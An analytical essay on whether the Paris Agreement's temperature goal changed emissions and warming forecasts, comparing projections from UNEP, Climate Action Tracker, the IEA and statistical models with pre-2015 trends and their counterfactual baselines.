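# Did the Paris temperature goal change emissions, investment and expectations?

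## The Paris temperature goal and what would count as an effect

The Paris Agreement is a treaty on climate change that 195 states and the European Union adopted on 12 December 2015. It entered into force in November 2016, and nearly every government has joined it. The United States has joined twice and left twice, most recently in January 2026. The parties aim to hold the rise in global average temperature "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to keep it to 1.5 °C. This aim, the best-known part of the treaty, is the Paris temperature goal, and governments face no penalty if the world misses it.

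Since 2015, forecasts of warming have come down, solar power has grown rapidly and many companies have promised to cut their emissions. The Paris temperature goal may have caused some of this, or very little. Cheaper technology and ordinary national politics could have led to much the same changes without it.

### What governments agreed

The *Paris Agreement* is a treaty under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Article 2 sets the temperature goal, and Article 4 turns it into a path for emissions. Global emissions are to peak as soon as possible and then fall quickly until they reach net zero, where what people emit and what they remove from the air are in balance, "in the second half of this century". The familiar 2050 date is stricter than the treaty's wording. It appears in a 2023 decision, in which the parties recognised that staying near 1.5°C requires net zero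 carbon dioxide by mid-century.

The treaty does not divide the goal among countries. Each government writes its own emissions pledge, called a nationally determined contribution or NDC, and files a new one every five years. Each NDC is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but the government judges what that is. Governments also report their emissions and progress, and outside experts review the reports. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake". This method is called pledge and review. The review must be "non-punitive", and the committee that oversees compliance must also be "non-adversarial".

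The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, bound 37 developed states and economies in transition, plus the European Union, to cut emissions by an average of 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, according to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period with 30% added, and could not take part in emissions trading until it had done so, according to the OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*. The Paris Agreement replaces these penalties with peer pressure. Schonhardt (2025), in *The Paris Agreement at 10*, attributes the lack of binding targets largely to resistance from the United States under President Obama.

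The court held that countries have a binding duty to file an NDC, and that the pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. Parties must also make their best efforts to achieve what they pledged, according to IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). But the opinion itself does not bind governments, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, and since it came almost ten years after the treaty, it cannot explain what anyone did in the meantime. Compliance has been loose even with the procedural duty to file. More than 100 countries had missed several deadlines for their latest NDCs before the UN talks of November 2025, Schonhardt reported. A year later, 167 parties had filed, according to a draft text from the following talks, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

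### Why a number without enforcement might matter

One answer comes from game theory, where a focal point is a salient option on which parties converge because each expects the others to choose it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) described asking a small sample of people in New Haven where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York on a given day, with no agreed place or hour and no way to communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Grand Central works even if it isn't the most convenient spot, because each person expects the other to expect it.

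Schelling thought that most focal points are prominent and unique. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, his respondents went to the crossroads, and on a map with many crossroads and one house, most of them went to the house. He also argued that focal points matter when people can talk. A negotiator who retreats from 60% to 50% can hold that position, but one who retreats to 49% looks as if he will keep conceding. The round number may have no great merit, but its defender can always ask where else they would stop.

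Climate negotiators could defend a limit of 1.9°C about as easily as one of 2.1°C, because each tenth of a degree does somewhat more harm than the last. But a round figure in a treaty gives finance ministers, banks and electricity companies the same reference point, and each can plan assuming that the others are using it too.

The origin of the figure matters less if the goal works as a focal point. Tol (2022), in *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets*, calls the targets political. He traces the 2°C limit to a 1995 advisory council report that he considers flawed, and finds even less support for 1.5°C. The court, by contrast, called 1.5°C a scientifically based consensus target. If Tol is right, the goal has a weak economic basis, but that hardly matters for a focal point, since Schelling's respondents needed only a place that everyone else would pick.

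Legal scholars have extended the idea to law in general. *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) presents law as a way to solve coordination problems, in which people mainly want to match what others do. According to *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, law can do this without sanctions or respect for the lawmaker. Drivers in a new society with no customs will probably follow whatever traffic rule the law sets, because each expects the rest to follow it. This works only if people have some reason to coordinate. In the paper's experiment with a staged property dispute, a mandatory rule changed behaviour only if the dispute had an element of coordination.

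This condition is the main reason to doubt that the Paris number could do much on its own. Cutting emissions is often closer to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does best by not cutting, whatever the others do. Knowing the number doesn't remove that incentive. *Socio-Political Feedback on the Path to Net Zero* (2022) notes that either a coordination game or a prisoners' dilemma can arise, depending on how uncertain the parties are about a catastrophe. Experimenters have also tested this in the laboratory, using thresholds. Still, the climate problem contains many smaller coordination problems. For example, a carmaker wants to know whether anyone will build charging stations, and a charging company wants to know whether anyone will build electric cars. A focal point would probably help most with problems like these, and least with deciding who bears the cost of cutting emissions.

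The evidence from bargaining experiments is mixed. In one experiment summarised by the American Economic Association, pairs of players had to divide up disks of different value, and many pairs ended in a game of chicken over the most valuable disk. Yet in one lopsided layout, the player on the left earned 10% more on average over 72 matches, although their only advantage was psychological.

The Paris goal also fits awkwardly with Schelling's requirement of uniqueness, because it has two figures and "well below" does not specify an exact one. The court found that decisions by the parties in 2021 and 2023 had made 1.5°C their "primary temperature goal". If so, the focal point was unclear in 2015 and became clearer some years later, and any effect that depends on it should have grown after 2021.

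### Routes from the goal to emissions

A temperature figure reaches the atmosphere only through people who burn fuel, regulate it or finance it. There are several ways this could happen.

The goal can affect emissions most directly through law. A parliament writes an emissions target into a statute and cites the goal as its reason, and regulators then issue rules that close coal plants or make pollution expensive. Courts can also assess a government's plans against the goal. These steps leave dated documents.

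Investors' expectations can change before any law does. If lenders come to believe that governments will tighten their climate policies, they will expect a new coal mine to earn money for fewer years and will charge more to finance it, so some mines will never open. Article 2 includes an aim to make finance flows consistent with low emissions, but the treaty can affect investment this way only if investors believe governments intend to carry it out. Otherwise, it does not change their expectations and gives them no reason to reprice anything.

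Companies also have to plan for the distant future. A power station may run for forty years, so a firm that builds one today has to guess what policies will be in place in the 2050s and 2060s. A shared goal can give the firm an assumption to plan around, and give shareholders and customers a standard for judging its plans. Corporate net-zero pledges are a visible example.

The goal could also have an effect through early purchases. When governments and firms buy solar panels or batteries that are still expensive, manufacturers produce more and gain experience, and prices fall. Later buyers choose the same products because they are cheap, and may not care about the climate. Euan Graham, an analyst at the energy think tank Ember, described such a chain to Schonhardt, in which national targets, institutions and finance came first, followed by more deployment and then lower prices. A modest push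 could eventually have a large effect by this route, but the route is also the hardest to trace, because most of the later buyers never respond to the goal.

### Four causes that people run together

"Paris worked" can mean at least two different things, and in each case there are alternative explanations that don't require a treaty. The table lists all of these explanations and the evidence we would expect to find if each were the main cause.

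| Candidate cause | What it covers | What one should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The temperature number | The 2°C and 1.5°C figures | Laws and company plans that cite the figure, and that tighten when attention moves from 2°C to 1.5°C |
| The treaty's procedure | NDCs, five-year renewal, reporting, the stocktake | Pledges that tighten around the renewal dates, whatever the number |
| National policies | Subsidies, standards, carbon prices and coal closures that governments choose for reasons of their own, such as clean air or energy security | Change that follows each country's elections and budgets, with wide differences between parties to the same treaty |
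| Technology costs | Cheaper solar, wind and batteries, and in some places cheaper gas | Change that follows prices, begins before 2015 where prices fell early, and reaches places with little climate policy |

The rows overlap. Cheap solar power is a rival explanation if its price was falling anyway, but it is an effect of the goal if buyers who took Paris seriously brought the price down. The answer depends on who bought the early panels and why.

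National policies can also shape pledges under the treaty. Many governments prepared their first pledges before the Paris conference opened, and a government that already planned to close its coal plants could include the closures in its pledge. Comparing pledges with later emissions would then overstate the treaty's effect, because the pledge would only record existing policy.

### Comparing with a world that did not happen

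The effect of the goal is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. What would have happened is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. What people can observe is the change since 2015, which mixes two things:

observed change = effect of the goal + change that would have come anyway

Many public claims about Paris report what has changed since the agreement without showing that the agreement caused it. Laurence Tubiana, one of the treaty's architects, told reporters at its tenth anniversary that "There is a before [Paris,] and after". The draft text at the November 2026 talks in Antalya stated that the agreement "is working", on the grounds that expected warming had fallen from more than 4°C in some earlier projections to around 2.6°C. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact, but according to Carbon Brief's *COP31*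 (2026), the problem was its weakness on fossil fuels and finance, not its reasoning about cause and effect.

Comparing emissions before and after the goal was adopted doesn't show how much of the change it caused. Suppose a country's power stations all burned coal in 2015 and emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Ten years later, gas supplies half of the same amount of electricity. Gas emits roughly half as much per unit, so emissions have fallen by a quarter, to 75 million tonnes. If gas was simply cheaper and the power companies would have switched anyway, the counterfactual is also 75 million tonnes and the goal had no effect. If parliament passed a coal rule because of the goal, and emissions would have fallen only to 80 million tonnes without it, the goal is responsible for 5 of the 25 million tonnes.

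The United States is the closest real example, since cheap shale gas was displacing coal there well before 2015. The error of attributing later changes in emissions to the Paris goal is easier to see when emissions rise. Schonhardt reported that US emissions were set to rise slightly in 2025, partly because of the weather and more coal burning, and nobody would conclude from this that the Paris goal raises emissions.

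For the same reason, whether the world meets the goal is a separate question from whether the goal had an effect. Warming could exceed 1.5°C by a wide margin even if the parties emit far less than they would have without the goal. The parties could also meet a target that required nothing beyond what they would have done anyway.

The usual way to estimate a counterfactual is to find a comparison group, but here there is almost none because nearly every country joined the agreement. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as comparing firms that stood to lose more from climate policy with firms that stood to lose less. *Propensity score with factor loadings* (2025), a study of European share returns, tests its method by repeating the analysis on the years before the treaty with a made-up policy date. A clear effect at that date would have meant that the method was picking up older trends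 or other policies. The study concludes that its main estimates were mostly due to the agreement, although it is impossible to tell from share returns alone which part of the agreement investors cared about.

Another substitute for observing a world without the treaty is to ask experts to imagine one. The OECD surveyed 70 government experts from 64 countries, along with 178 people outside government. Among the government experts, average agreement that cutting emissions was a national priority rose from about 66% for 2015 to 84% for 2024, while for a world without the treaty it stayed between 50% and 60%. This large gap is weak evidence about emissions, because officials who have worked under an agreement for ten years are not neutral judges of it. They were also comparing the whole treaty with no treaty, so their answers can't be used to separate the effect of the temperature goal from that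 of the treaty's procedures.

The most common substitute is a pre-Paris baseline, a forecast made in or before 2015. Its advantage is that nobody could adjust it afterwards to make the treaty look more effective. But if the forecasters overestimated the future price of solar panels, for example, the gap between forecast and outcome reflects that error as well as anything governments did.

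## How much the warming forecasts fell, and why

The most common argument that Paris worked is that warming forecasts have fallen. In 2015, groups that modelled existing policies expected roughly 3.4 to 4°C of warming by 2100. The same groups now expect 2.4 to 2.9°C. A drop of about a degree would be a very large achievement if the treaty had caused it, but forecasts can also fall when modellers correct errors or change their methods.

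### From policies to degrees

Forecasters first estimate what each country will emit in 2030 or 2035. For a current-policy projection, they assume that only the policies already in place continue. For a pledge projection, they assume that governments also do what they have promised in their NDCs. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes both kinds every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The 2025 edition included policies that governments had adopted by November 2024, plus the rollbacks that the United States had announced by September 2025, according to Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*.

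Hardly any government has a detailed policy for 2070, so forecasters have to extend the emissions path to 2100. UNEP assumes that governments keep making a similar effort after 2035. In December 2015 the Climate Action Tracker, a group of research institutes that assesses national climate policies, made the same kind of assumption about the years after 2030 and expected 2.7°C of warming if governments carried out their pledges. Climate Interactive, a modelling group, expected 3.5°C from the same round of pledges because it assumed no further action, according to a post republished by Desdemona Despair (2015). The presentation of UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2015* (2015) included a warning that assumptions about the period after 2030 determine much of the outcome in 2100.

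The last step is a simple climate model, which produces a range of temperatures because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. The tracker's 2.7°C was a median, with an even chance of more or less warming, and the 68% range ran from 2.2 to 3.4°C (Jeffery, Fyson and colleagues, 2015, *2.7°C is not enough*). UNEP instead reports the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, so its figures are higher than the tracker's for the same emissions. In the tracker's 2015 forecast, that level was about 0.3°C above the median.

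A rough calculation shows how much forecasts of warming in 2100 depend on what they assume about emissions after 2035. Five years of emissions at the current level add around 200 billion tonnes (Gt) of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to UNEP's 2026 summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Long-term warming is now about 1.4°C, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. If emissions stay level until 2035, they add 0.2°C. If they then stay level until 2100, the remaining 65 years add another 1.3°C and warming reaches 2.9°C. If they instead fall in a straight line to zero by 2100, those years add only 0.65°C and warming reaches about 2.25°C. The two cases therefore differ by 0.65°C in 2100, although their emissions are the same until 2035. This calculation leaves out any change in methane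 and other gases.

### The main series since 2015

UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell by a little more than a degree between the adoption of the Paris Agreement and 2025. It was just below 4°C at adoption, according to IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* (2025), and 2.8°C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). The UNEP report also gives 3–3.5°C as the warming predicted at adoption. Subtracting 2.8°C from that range gives a fall of only 0.2 to 0.7°C, but the range was a pledge projection, which assumed that governments would carry out everything they had promised, including promises that depended on foreign help. The pledge projection fell to 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 but was back up to 2.6°C in 2026, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

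Climate Action Tracker put warming under current policies at 3.6°C in December 2015. Its estimate had fallen to 2.7°C by 2021 and stayed there until 2024. It then dipped to 2.6°C and returned to 2.7°C in the tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, has two main forecasts. Its current-policies scenario covers only measures already in law or in force, while its stated-policies scenario also covers plans that are firmly developed but not yet in force, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*. In its *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023), the IEA expected 2.4°C of warming under stated policies and said this was 1°C lower than before Paris, which implies a pre-Paris forecast of about 3.4°C. Its 2026 outlook has the world on course for at least 2.4°C.

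Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025) based their forecasts on past data rather than on laws or pledges, as the Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?* explains. They split each country's emissions into population, output per person and carbon intensity, which is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. They then fitted a statistical model to the history of each factor in every country. The model links the countries, so estimates for those with poor data draw on patterns elsewhere. The researchers converted emissions to warming using the nearly straight-line relationship between total carbon dioxide emitted and temperature rise. The median forecast was about 2.6°C with data up to 2015 and 2.4°C with data up to 2024.

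| Series | 2015 | In between | Latest | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNEP, current policies (66% chance of staying below) | just below 4°C | 3.1°C (2024), 2.8°C (2025) | 2.8°C (2026) | about 1.1°C |
| UNEP, pledges (66% chance of staying below) | 3–3.5°C | 2.6–2.8°C (2024), 2.3–2.5°C (2025) | 2.6°C (2026) | 0.4–0.9°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies (median) | 3.6°C | 2.7°C (2021–2024), 2.6°C (2025) | 2.7°C (2026) | 0.9°C |
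| Climate Action Tracker, pledges with long-term targets (median) | 2.7°C | 2.2°C (2025) | 2.1°C (2026) | 0.6°C |
| IEA, stated policies | about 3.4°C | 2.4°C (2023) | at least 2.4°C (2026) | about 1°C |
| Jiang, Shi and Raftery, statistical (median) | 2.6°C | | 2.4°C (data to 2024) | 0.2°C |

### Why the falls differ in size

Excluding the pledge projections, the latest forecasts range from 2.4 to 2.8°C. The 2015 forecasts ranged from 2.6°C to just below 4°C. Because the latest forecasts differ much less than the 2015 ones, how far each fell depends mostly on where it started.

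The starting points differed because forecasters made different assumptions about how much progress would have happened anyway. The world economy had been using less and less carbon per unit of output for decades before 2015. Jiang, Shi and Raftery projected that trend forward, so their 2015 forecast already included a good deal of further improvement. The groups that worked from lists of policies counted only policies that governments had adopted, plus similar effort later. When those groups update their lists, some of the improvement that would have happened anyway appears as a fall in projected warming.

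The 0.2°C is therefore the figure in the table that comes closest to measuring unexpected change. However, it would leave out any effect of Paris that is still to come. A law that will close coal plants in 2032 changes the tracker's forecast as soon as its analysts include it, but it changes a statistical forecast only when emissions respond.

The chance of more than 3°C of warming changed more than the median did, falling from 26% to 9%, according to the Royal Statistical Society. That may matter more than the median to anyone worried about catastrophe. Some of this fall would have happened without any change in policy. A forecaster in 2024 has nine more years of data than one in 2015 and nine fewer years to predict, so very high and very low outcomes both tend to become less likely. The chance of staying below 2°C is still only 17%.

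In the same work, projected annual emissions stay roughly flat for the rest of the century with the earlier data but fall by 64% with the newer data. This lowers projected warming by only 0.2°C, because warming depends on the total amount emitted, and a decline spread over 75 years cuts that total by a much smaller percentage than it cuts emissions in the final year.

### Why progress stalled after 2021

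Nearly all of the 0.9°C fall in the tracker's forecast came between 2015 and 2021. Since then, its analysts write, climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", with good and bad developments cancelling each other out. The IEA's figures have also changed little since 2023.

UNEP's 2025 edition raised its projection of US emissions in 2030 by 1 Gt from the year before, mainly because of policy reversals, as Tandon and Keating reported. Lower projections for China and several other countries outweighed this increase. UNEP expected China's emissions to peak in 2025 and then fall by 0.3 to 1.4 Gt by 2030, as renewable electricity grew faster than demand for power.

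New pledges did little to lower the forecasts. No G20 country had strengthened its 2030 target, and UNEP found that the latest NDCs had no effect on the gap between promised emissions in 2030 and the level the temperature goal requires. The American exit from the treaty removed a pledge from the total, which the tracker estimates adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. UNEP rounds this to 0.1°C. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) partly attributes the worse UN figures of 2026 to the United States.

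The stall counts against the argument that the temperature goal helps by giving countries a clear focal point. Warming projections based on current policies fell while the goal combined two targets with the vague phrase "well below", then stopped falling after the parties agreed in 2021 to concentrate on 1.5°C.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Without the goal, forecast warming might have risen over the same years because of the war in Ukraine, the energy crisis and the change of government in Washington, in which case a flat forecast would hide a real effect. The goal may also have mainly influenced promises about 2050 and later, which a current-policy projection leaves out. The tracker projects 1.9°C of warming if governments meet every target they have announced, including net zero. But that figure hasn't improved in the past year, and UNEP's equivalent was 1.9°C in both 2024 and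 2025.

### When a fall is only a revision

UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in its 2024 report to 2.8°C in its 2025 report. UNEP attributed about 0.2°C of the drop to updated policies and new pledges, and the other 0.1°C to changes in method. It added that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C, leaving roughly 0.1°C of progress.

In that edition, expected emissions under current policies rose slightly for 2030, mainly because of the United States, but fell slightly for 2035, because UNEP had better estimates of other countries' policies for that year. Forecasters extend the emissions path to 2100 from its last few years, so a small change in 2035 can affect the warming forecast more than a change in 2030.

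Revisions to data and methods can also raise a forecast. The tracker's forecast rose from 2.6 to 2.7°C in 2026, mostly because of updated historical data and refined policy projections. Its analysts say major policy developments were not the main reason. The rise therefore doesn't prove that governments are abandoning the Paris goal, just as not all of UNEP's 0.3°C drop is evidence of their commitment to it.

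Forecasts made at about the same time differ by similar amounts. A chart in SRM360's *Longer-term emissions projections under current policies* puts the IEA at 2.9°C, UNEP and the research firm Rhodium at 2.8°C and the tracker at 2.6°C. The IEA's 2.9°C under current policies is half a degree above the 2.4°C it gave for stated policies in 2023, so the choice of which plans to count as policy changes the forecast by about half as much as the whole fall the agency reports since Paris. UNEP published two different figures within two months in 2026. Its report on overshoot, the period in which warming exceeds a limit before people bring it back down, gave roughly 2.6°C without policy changes, according to Carrier Management, and its October Emissions Gap Report gave 2.8°C. The figures might differ because one is a median and the other is given at a 66% level.

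Agreement between the series is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups share data. UNEP's 2015 assessment drew on eight global studies, including the tracker's and the IEA's. UNEP also used the tracker's 2025 data in its 2026 edition. The tracker used the IEA's 2014 outlook for its 2015 projection of India. If the IEA expected too much coal in 2014, some of that error probably entered the other forecasts.

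Changes in method don't explain the whole of the decade's fall. According to IISD, UNEP acknowledged that these changes make direct comparison over ten years difficult, but still concluded that projected warming had come down significantly. A fall of about a degree is several times larger than the revisions that UNEP and the tracker have quantified for single years. But a change of 0.1°C from one edition to the next gives almost no information about policy.

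### Whether the world was heading for 5°C

At the opening of the UN climate talks in November 2025, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said that without the Paris Agreement the world would still be heading for "unchecked heating, of up to 5 degrees", and that the agreement had brought projected warming below 3°C. His organisation, the UNFCCC, published a graph showing one range of rapidly rising emissions, for the path before Paris, and another of emissions that peak and decline.

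Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, criticized this comparison in *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. Pielke (2025) argues that the red cone was a mistaken forecast and the blue cone is a better one, so the gap between them measures the forecasters' error, not the effect of a treaty.

Pielke's argument depends on how much coal use the scenarios assumed. The red cone came from a family of scenarios that researchers began to develop in 2005. In the most extreme of these, coal use per person rises throughout the century. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi examined this assumption in 2017 and, by Pielke's account, found that it conflicted with trends in the energy system, rested on an untested theory and repeated errors from decades of earlier energy forecasts. In 2020 Pielke, Ritchie and other colleagues compared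 the scenarios with actual emissions and near-term energy outlooks. Actual emissions were far below the coal-heavy paths, and Pielke concludes that the world was never heading towards them.

The timing supports his argument. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their criticism two years after Paris, too soon for the treaty to have transformed the world's power systems, and based it on trends and errors going back decades. By 2020 the gap between the scenarios and reality was already clear.

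Another problem with the 5°C figure is that many of the high scenarios were never meant to forecast what governments would do. The baselines that the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, assessed in 2014 left out all climate policy after 2010. In these baselines, emissions reach about 70 to 90 Gt in 2050 and warming passes 4°C in most cases, according to UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2015* (2015). Anyone who subtracts today's current-policy projection from such a baseline credits Paris with every policy that governments adopted between 2010 and 2015. In December 2015, forecasts based on the policies then in place were already below 5°C, at 3.6°C from the tracker and just under 4°C from UNEP.

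The warming forecast fell by about 1°C if the earlier and later figures use the same kind of scenario and the same odds, whereas Stiell's version implies a fall of more than 2°C. His phrase "up to" is partly defensible, because the climate might respond more strongly to emissions than the central estimate, but a stronger response would also raise the forecast of less than 3°C.

### Whether moderate baselines fell too

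Defenders of the treaty can make their case without the 5°C figure. The tracker's 3.6°C forecast was based on policies that governments had in 2015, and it fell by 0.9°C. UNEP's current-policy forecast fell by more. If only the extreme scenarios had been wrong, these more moderate forecasts should have stayed about the same.

Enerdata's *EnerFuture 2025* (2025) provides a similar test from a commercial forecaster. Before Paris, Enerdata's scenario for existing policies had carbon dioxide emissions climbing steadily to 50 Gt in 2050. Actual emissions in 2024 were 39 Gt, about 3 Gt more than in 2015 but significantly less than in any of the firm's pre-Paris scenarios. Enerdata takes this as proof that efforts to limit climate change are making a difference, but the result would look the same if the firm had expected too much economic growth, too much coal or too little solar power.

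Total greenhouse gas emissions show less progress. In 2015, UNEP expected existing policies to lead to emissions of 60 Gt in 2030 (range 58 to 62 Gt). *INDCs lower projected warming to 2.7˚C* (Gütschow, Jeffery and colleagues, 2015) gave the tracker's range as 58 to 61 Gt. The world emitted 58.4 Gt in 2025. If emissions stay level until 2030, they will be only slightly below UNEP's central estimate. The comparison is rough because the 2015 studies used older conversion factors for methane and other gases and treated forests inconsistently. Still, it suggests that much of the fall in projected warming comes from what forecasters now expect after 2030, and less from what has happened so far.

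Pielke would add that even the moderate baselines were too high. He objects to journalists using the IEA's older scenarios to show where the world was going, because he considers those coal-heavy too. He has a point, since the groups borrow so much from each other. UNEP's 2026 summary also partly supports him. Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than predicted ten years ago. If forecasters underestimate solar power every year, they will keep lowering their projections whether or not there is a treaty.

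A persistent forecasting error doesn't prove Pielke right either. Forecasters may have missed the growth of solar because they misjudged the technology, or because governments bought more of it than anyone expected. Pielke prefers to look at carbon intensity itself, which doesn't depend on forecasts, and he finds no acceleration after 2015.

Baselines from late 2015 can also hide part of the treaty's effect. The tracker's pledge projection fell by 0.4°C between December 2014 and October 2015, before countries adopted the agreement. Gütschow and colleagues attributed most of this to developing countries, above all China. Adding China's cap on coal to their model lowered the country's projected 2030 emissions by 1.1 Gt, and new measures in India took off about another 1 Gt. China may have adopted the cap partly to have something to bring to Paris, or it may have acted because of smog, in which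 case the cap has nothing to do with the treaty. A late-2015 baseline already includes the cap, so comparisons with it cannot detect any effect that preparations for Paris had on China's decision.

Moderate baselines for warming fell by about 1°C where forecasters worked from policies and by 0.2°C where statisticians extrapolated from history. The second figure depends least on opinions about the future of coal. Unexpected progress, whatever its cause, probably lowered expected warming by an amount between the two.

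### What the IEA's pre-Paris baseline adds

The IEA has done more than the others to explain why its forecast fell. In 2023 it compared its stated-policies scenario with a 2015 baseline, which it calls the Pre-Paris Baseline Scenario. Projected energy-related carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 were 7.5 Gt lower in the newer scenario. For scale, the energy sector emitted a record 37 Gt in 2022.

| Source of the difference in 2030 | Gt of CO2 | Share |
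| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar and wind power | 5 | about two-thirds |
| Electric vehicles | nearly 1 | about one-eighth |
| Everything else | about 1.5 | about one-fifth |
| Total | 7.5 | |

The decomposition shows that steel, aviation, farming and home heating can account for very little of the fall in the IEA's forecast for 2030. Whether Paris lowered that forecast therefore depends mainly on why people built so many more solar panels and wind turbines than the agency had expected.

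Most of the 1°C fall depends on the assumption that solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars will keep displacing fossil fuels for decades after 2030, when the decomposition ends. If the gap between the two forecasts grew steadily from zero in 2015 to 7.5 Gt a year in 2030, it would save about 56 Gt by then. At 0.1°C for every 200 Gt, that would avoid about 0.03°C of warming. If the gap then stayed at 7.5 Gt a year until 2100, it would save another 525 Gt, or roughly 0.26°C. A full degree requires savings of about 2,000 Gt, so the gap would have to average about 28 Gt a year after 2030, about three-quarters of what the energy sector emitted in 2022. Methane and other gases could account for part of the difference, and the IEA may have changed its climate calculations between the two forecasts.

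Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, and the newer one dates from 2023, before the American policy reversals of 2025. UNEP estimates that those reversals added 1 Gt to projected US emissions in 2030. The IEA's stated-policies scenario also includes measures that were not yet in force, which governments can drop.

The larger difficulty is that the IEA sorted the 7.5 Gt by technology rather than by cause. It describes the growth of solar and wind as "policy driven", but in the same passage it gives policies, expanding markets and falling costs as joint drivers. The IEA's *Credible pathways to 1.5°C* credits the 1°C to falling technology costs and new policies together, without dividing it between them. The policies were also not necessarily responses to Paris. A government can subsidise solar factories to win export markets, or wind farms to import less gas, and the resulting cuts would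 appear in the same 5 Gt as those from a law that cites the 2°C limit. Working out the treaty's share would require a third scenario, with the solar prices and energy policies that the world would have had if the Paris conference had failed.

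## Whether emissions left their earlier path after 2015

Comparing recorded emissions since 2015 with earlier trends is a simpler test than relying on forecasts for 2100, which depend on guesses about policies and technologies that don't exist yet. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 5.6% from 2015 to 2024, close to the 5.3% forecast from trends up to 2015 alone, so they did not fall below their earlier path. But the total combines fast economic growth with a fast fall in carbon intensity, and the statistician who led the forecasting work credits Paris with the fall.

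### Output and carbon intensity since 2015

Emissions are the product of three factors:

emissions = population × income per person × carbon intensity

Population times income per person is total economic output, so the equation is true by definition. It shows which factor changed when emissions change, but not why. Population changes slowly and no government wants lower incomes, so climate policy works mainly through carbon intensity.

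World output grew by 41% from 2015 to 2024, or 3.9% a year, according to Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025) in *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*. They measure output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of output, fell by 25%, or 3.1% a year. Emissions therefore rose by about 6% (1.41 × 0.75 = 1.06). In their first NDCs, governments had in effect promised a 31% fall in intensity over the same years. With the same growth in output, that would have cut emissions by only 3%.

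To estimate what emissions would have been if earlier trends had continued, the researchers used the same statistical model as in their warming forecasts, fitted to data for 1960 to 2015. In the model, American income per person drifts upwards with random ups and downs, and other countries catch up at their own speeds. Each country's carbon intensity follows its own long-run trend, and departures from that trend fade over time. The researchers simulated many possible futures for each country, multiplied population, income per person and carbon intensity to get emissions, and added up the countries. The median forecast is the middle result, and the 90% range contains nine in ten results. The model has no term for the Paris Agreement, so its forecast can serve as a counterfactual.

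| Change from 2015 to 2024 | Median forecast from trends to 2015 | Implied by first NDC | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World emissions | +5.3% | −7% | +5.6% |
| World carbon intensity | −20% | −31% | −25% |
| China, carbon intensity | −25% | −36% | −37% |
| United States, emissions | +2% | −15% | −10% |
| United States, carbon intensity | −18% | −34% | −32% |
| Germany, emissions | −2% | −9% | −28% |

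China kept its pledge and still emitted 18% more, because it had promised only to lower emissions per unit of GDP and its economy grew quickly. Germany cut its emissions three times as much as its first pledge implied, so the pledge can hardly have forced the cuts.

Raftery told the University of Washington's news service that efforts in response to Paris "did change the course of things", but that economic growth cancelled out the effect. If emissions intensity had fallen by only 20%, as forecast, and output had still grown by 41%, emissions would have risen by about 13% instead of about 6%. The extra fall in intensity therefore cut emissions by around 7% of their 2015 level, or roughly 2.5 Gt a year by 2024 on Enerdata's figures, which would be a large effect if Paris had caused it.

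The forecast gives little support for this claim. The 90% range for the fall in intensity was 8 to 27%, which includes the actual fall of 25%. If the upper half of the range is shaped like a bell curve, a fall of 25% or more had about a one in eight chance without any change in the underlying trends. Jiang and colleagues also take the new data to confirm that their model is well calibrated, but if a model without the treaty still describes the years after 2015 well, those years are weak evidence that the treaty changed much. Raftery wrote more cautiously on Springer Nature's Research Communities site that "we can't claim for sure" that Paris caused the improvement.

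Fast growth can also lower carbon intensity without any climate policy. *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes* (de Silva and Tenreyro, 2021) found that across 186 countries, a 1% rise in income per person went with a rise of only about 0.7% in emissions, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and years. The median forecasts for emissions and intensity together imply output growth of about 32%, so actual output was about 7% higher than forecast. At that ratio, the extra output alone would lower intensity by about 2%. Intensity was about 6% below its forecast, so unexpected growth might account for a third of the difference.

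The range is too wide to rule out an effect from Paris. If the treaty had made intensity fall half a percentage point faster each year, the total fall over nine years would have been about 24% instead of 20%, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Why Pielke found no acceleration

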